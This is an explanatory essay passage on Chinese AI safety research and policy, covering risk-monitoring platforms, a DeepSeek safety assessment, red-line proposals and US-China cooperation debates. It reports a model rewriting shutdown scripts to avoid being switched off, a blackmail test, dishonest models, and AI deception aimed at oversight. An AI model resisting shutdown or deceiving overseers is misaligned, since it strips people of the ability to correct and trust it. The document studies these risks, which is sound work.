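The framework covers seven areas, among them cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs outside human control. In the first round of tests, all the recent frontier models fell in the green or yellow zones and none crossed a red line. AI45Lab, which publishes the framework and its tests, has since issued an update with scales for severity and likelihood, two of CAICT's three variables, and a recommendation to repeat the assessments periodically. But under a threshold system, a developer has to act once a model reaches the threshold, even if the risk was ranked low beforehand. The system is weak because it relies on developers to suspend their own products voluntarily.

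Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, follows models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which covers behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

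A less capable model can have a higher risk index than a more capable one if it has much weaker safeguards against misuse. As a simplified example with invented numbers (not the platform's own formula), suppose the index is capability multiplied by the percentage by which the safety score falls short of 100. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90 gets 80 × 0.1, or 8. A less capable model with scores of 50 and 40 gets 50 × 0.6, or 30.

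In the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached so far rose by 50% in a year for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. These records can never fall, and they do not measure how dangerous a typical model is or how likely loss of control is. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low, while the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

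Like any benchmark, the platform measures proxies, and one of its proxies for loss of control is honesty. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. A dishonest model may misreport what it can do or has done, which would make it harder to control. But a model might also score badly because it tells users what they want to hear, without any tendency to resist correction. CAICT's low estimate and Concordia AI's rising index can both be right, because CAICT was judging how likely AGI is to escape control soon, while Concordia AI was measuring traits of existing models that could make control harder.

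Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating. A likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and check fairly easily whether it does, but checking that a model isn't deceiving them is much harder.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This rise is far steeper than in the first results, but some of it may come from the new version of the platform rather than the new models. The comparison is sound only if older models went through the same tests.

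### Testing DeepSeek

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to examine a single model more closely, and Concordia AI published the results in November 2026. Published safety results are rare for Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies, and only nine of those releases had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

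Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model less capable of causing serious harm than the best proprietary and open-weight models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on selected biology benchmarks. In the loss-of-control tests, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% when it ran with extra guardrails.

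The 40% figure may not describe ordinary use, where it would be alarming. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, and advises caution about the results. As with the blackmail test on Claude 4, this awareness could have made the figure too high or too low.

The findings on safeguards are easier to interpret. When attackers adapted their methods to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the kind of risk. DeepSeek can use guardrails on its own service, but people who download an open-weight model can run it without them. A less capable model may therefore be more dangerous in practice than a more capable one, as in the invented example above.

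DeepSeek paid for the work, but the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings. These are good terms, but they cannot remove the ordinary commercial pressure on a tester that wants developers to hire it again.

### Counting the research

Concordia AI also measures how much Chinese researchers work on these risks. Its "State of AI Safety in China" reports appeared in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), covers technical research, domestic and international governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. It deals with general-purpose frontier models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out autonomous weapons, one of Zeng's main short-term worries, and security issues such as the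 theft of model weights.

Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that were about frontier models and had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found an average of six a month over seven months in 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The 2026 edition gives about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

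The last two figures are the safest to compare because they come from the same edition, and they show a rise of nearly 60% in ten months. The jump from 15 to 57 is less certain because 15 is a six-month average and 57 is apparently the count for a single month. Conference deadlines can easily make one month unusually busy.

The rule about frontier models also affects the trend. The 2024 edition notes that it excludes many safety papers on smaller models, and that this partly explains why it found so little research on how models work internally. As researchers switch to larger models, their papers enter the count even if their questions have not changed. Chinese output on frontier safety has almost certainly grown a great deal, but these counts cannot show whether it has grown faster than Chinese AI research as a whole.

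The number of leading research groups also needs careful interpretation. Concordia AI listed 13 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, although interest was rising, because it had tightened its rule for inclusion. To qualify, a group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three frontier safety papers. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Because the minimum is fixed at three papers, more groups will qualify whenever everyone publishes more.

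The 2024 edition found that expert discussion had become more specific. Chinese experts were debating red lines that AI must not cross, minimum levels of funding for safety research and AI's effects on biosecurity. Several industry associations had set up safety projects, but mostly on content and data security. Concordia AI's newsletters have since added voices from outside computer science. In late 2025 they highlighted an essay by Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, who warned that models with their safeguards removed could make biological terrorism easier. Collections like these record the views of concerned experts but don't measure how many experts share them.

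Concordia AI has an interest in the results because it argues for international cooperation on AI safety, and that case is easier to make abroad if Chinese safety research is growing and Chinese experts share foreign worries. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the first edition with other participants at the Bletchley summit. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed OpenAI staff on cooperation in San Francisco in October 2026. This interest is a reason to check the borderline cases, though it doesn't show that the counts are wrong. Anyone can check them for the 2024 edition, because Concordia AI published its full list of papers and its method for choosing them.

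## What they want done, and how much influence they have

A rising risk index has no effect unless someone is required to act on it. Proposals from China's safety-minded scholars range from outright bans that would need inspectors with real powers to pledges that companies only have to sign.

### Red lines

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, begin with how a disaster would unfold. Something triggers a fault, the AI system starts to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity's survival. A red line should interrupt that sequence by removing the trigger, letting people react quickly or slowing the spread. The authors propose that an AI system must never:

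- bypass or mislead human oversight
- help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, for instance by taking over all of a country's self-driving cars
- change the operating rules of infrastructure such as energy, healthcare or financial systems, unless human operators authorise it
- independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity, such as weapons of mass destruction

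The authors concede that these rules need more work. They define only roughly which decisions are "critical" enough to need human oversight, and they note that AI could have undue influence through social media while obeying every formal rule. The ban on acting against masses of people covers mass surveillance, with a possible exception where society has approved it through democratic processes or individual consent. Read literally, the ban would restrict governments, including China's, as well as terrorists, and the authors do not say who would judge whether people had consented. The research ban would still allow risky research under strict human supervision if it were crucial to further AI development, and work on self-improving AI could easily meet that test.

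The IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 had already produced five red lines. AI must not copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its designers and regulators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". Zeng signed the statement, but his own paper calls its list "somewhat ad hoc" because it lacked a theoretical framework. Zeng and his co-authors fit all five IDAIS lines into their four and add only the ban on acting against masses of people, so the two lists differ less than this criticism suggests.

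A red line also needs a consequence for crossing it. The first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, recommended immediately shutting down the system and all its copies, as the Berkeley research centre CHAI reported in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. This is feasible if the model runs only in its developer's data centres, but not if it is open-weight and thousands of people have downloaded it.

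IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 Venice meeting, calls for developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Under its proposal, countries could eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance. Yao signed this statement too. If regulators demanded the theoretical guarantees that he says AI lacks, no company could release a frontier model. Regulators would more likely accept test results, and the rule's effectiveness would then depend on the quality of the tests.

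The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems, which makes tests unreliable. The signatories, who included Yao, Xue and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, stated that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had largely placed such risks in the future. According to IDAIS, the signatories wanted rigorous testing before release, monitoring both before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that an international body could help to verify.

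Verifying compliance with the red lines would be the hardest part, because a model may deceive people only when nobody is testing it. The red lines also need to specify how much deception is too much. Zeng's first red line forbids even the capability to mislead human overseers, and if the Shanghai signatories are right, some current models have already crossed it.

The London meeting in April 2026 addressed attacks by people using AI and produced the most practical proposals of the series, which Tsinghua AIR reprints in full. Governments and developers would agree on a level of hacking capability that triggers tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories also wanted a legal compact, so that the system would not rely on voluntary commitments alone. If a new model could find unknown flaws in hospital software, for example, the developer would first give it to verified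 defenders, who could repair the flaws before anyone else had access. People who got access later to the most capable hacking models might have to prove their identity.

For biology, the signatories want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also want tiered oversight, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. The authorities would get early access, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. The signatories want developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which they call one of the few measures available for such models, but not a lasting solution. These rules would affect China directly, because Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all publish open models.

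### Stopping a dangerous system

Zeng also helped design an international emergency system. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, with contributions from about 40 experts. According to Concordia AI's summary, countries would agree through the United Nations on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and jointly restrict AI use in sensitive areas related to CBRN weapons and missiles. Shared tests would give early warning across borders. If the tests revealed a catastrophic risk, an emergency protocol could suspend the experiments and halt the model's deployment.

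This would work only if somebody had the authority to decide that a test result was serious enough, and if governments could then make companies stop. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants Chinese law to explicitly empower the State Council to suspend high-risk AI, under strict criteria. But he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now, and the legislature has not treated one as urgent. The Chinese government could probably stop a company without a new statute. It is harder to agree on which test results should make companies stop, particularly if Beijing and Washington would both have to accept that standard from a UN body.

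Governments may also have other priorities. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue on AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

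### "Safe zones" between rivals

Xue made a more modest proposal at Senator Sanders's Capitol Hill meeting, which he and Zeng joined by video on the evening of 29 April 2026, Washington time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue told Sanders that international efforts were fragmented because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the main AI powers apart. He proposed that China and the United States find "safe zones", areas where both would gain from cooperating despite their rivalry. His institute's account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), lists work on safety technology, mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared risk-monitoring systems.

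Researchers could share methods for detecting deception without revealing much, but sharing a good test of hacking ability may mean sharing working attacks. Mutual recognition of safety tests would first require agreement on what the tests measure, since a Chinese "safety" score may partly reflect political reliability.

The *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

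Two weeks later, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (Wong 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). The two presidents were already expected to discuss AI safety, as Sanders had mentioned at the meeting, so the panel should not be credited with this.

Wong suggests a joint committee of officials and outside experts to agree on danger signs in models, and joint work against malicious groups that use AI. Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects less from cooperation. In an October 2026 interview, he argued that it could only be voluntary, because verification is difficult and involves each country's control of its technology. He thought warnings about malicious use, reports of abnormal incidents and exchanges between scientists were possible.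 These measures are close to what Xue wants, but they would not enforce a red line.

### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that AIIA had organised. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models and advance research on frontier safety. CnAISDA released a revised version in July 2025, by which time five more companies had joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo.

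The revision extended the promise on frontier research to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations. It did not specify the frontier risks, and it dropped the original's references to agents and embodied AI. Companies also promised to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies have kept these promises. CAICT and AIIA published brief summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about what any individual company does. Leading Chinese developers also rarely publish safety results, which isn't encouraging, although a company can keep a promise to test its models without publishing the results.

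At the Capitol Hill meeting, Xue cited the commitments as part of China's "agile" approach to governance. Regulators act quickly, expecting gaps in their first rules and fixing them later. They cooperate with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. This is a sensible way to regulate chatbots that invent facts, because regulators can learn from the mistakes. It is much less suitable for an irreversible loss of control, after which nobody may be able to fix the rules. Xue's exception for clear dangers could cover such cases, but only if regulators recognise the danger beforehand.

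### Do they move Chinese policy?

These scholars have influence if Chinese policy would be different without them. Officials may hold the same views for their own reasons, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. The government may also find the scholars useful abroad, whether or not it listens to them at home.

There is some direct evidence of influence. Xue told Sanders that China had started with a set of governance principles, and that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee behind them. Their views on human control could therefore have shaped an official text. But principles commit a government to little. The binding rules Xue named were laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and measures on generative AI. Zeng added new rules from ten ministries on humanlike chatbots, which include protections for children. None of these is mainly about mass casualties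 or AI escaping control, which matches Ng's account of the binding rules. Xue and Zeng both had good reason to present China's record well, so they would probably have mentioned any rules that were.

More recent official statements come closer to the scholars' concerns. Xi called in July 2026 for action to prevent loss of control, and version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September. Xi's call makes it hard to dismiss the subject as a foreign preoccupation, but it does not show who persuaded him, if anyone did. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in 2025, is at least as plausible a source as the four scholars. Officials could also have reached the same view by watching what new models can do. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers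 who hold that view can still want safeguards against loss of control, but they are unlikely to support stopping superintelligence.

The scholars have access to senior officials. In July 2025, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, although the official account does not specify which risks they discussed. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, IDAIS reported that Chinese officials had "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that such unofficial dialogues have informed later official negotiations. ITU is a UN agency, so its judgement carries more weight than the organisers'. But negotiators can learn from a statement and still leave its main demand out of the agreement.

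Zeng's World Internet Conference report was well placed to reach the regulator, because the Cyberspace Administration organises the conference. Concordia AI thought the report could shape the agency's views on safety. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

The scholars' usefulness to China's diplomacy is easier to see. At the World AI Conference in 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed an international AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. Respected scientists who can discuss loss of control with Western colleagues make China a more credible host. Xue's argument on Capitol Hill that the US-China AI race is an "inaccurate narrative" also suits Beijing, whether or not anybody builds a safe zone. The scholars' prominence abroad is therefore poor evidence of their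 influence at home, though none of this makes them insincere.

### The quarrel over slowing down

In September 2026 the scholars' position and the government's interests visibly diverged. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to the calls for a slowdown.

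The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and that he wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), adds that any near-term slowdown was supposed to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. A Chinese diplomat would have objected to this plan however worried he was about losing control of AI. Trump opposed a slowdown too, calling such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

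Guo's reply is therefore weak evidence that Beijing dismisses catastrophic risk, and better evidence that the scholars' influence is limited. Zeng had told the Capitol Hill meeting that he, Xue and the physicist Max Tegmark supported a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, and Yao had signed a similar call. Guo could have rejected Amodei's terms and still offered a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, but he called instead for "open and inclusive development".

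A year earlier, Dong Ting had argued that quarrels of this kind arise because defining AI risk has itself become a contest between countries. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and fallout, but nobody can convince everyone that AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so each side can choose the definition that suits it. According to Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), published in *China Daily* and then on the site of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes the companies that built them essential partners in controlling them.

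Huang makes a similar charge against Amodei's essay. He sees the call to slow down as an attempt to define AI safety, with the leading companies in charge of the rules.

Dong applies the argument to China as well. The phrase "AI safety is a global public good" challenges Western dominance and supports China's case for giving more countries a say. The same idea is central to the IDAIS statement from Venice and the 2024 paper that Xue led, so their definition is also suspect if being useful makes a definition suspect.

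The best reply is that a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Yao and Zeng have little to gain from making American companies look indispensable. Some of the evidence also comes from tests of Chinese models by CAICT and Concordia AI. Dong accepts part of this reply, writing that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

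The objection is stronger against particular remedies. Someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still reject a plan that lets American companies set the standards while restricting China's access to chips. The objection applies less to the London proposals, because they ask both countries to build their own testing capacity, and a threshold based on hacking ability would apply to the most capable models first, regardless of country.
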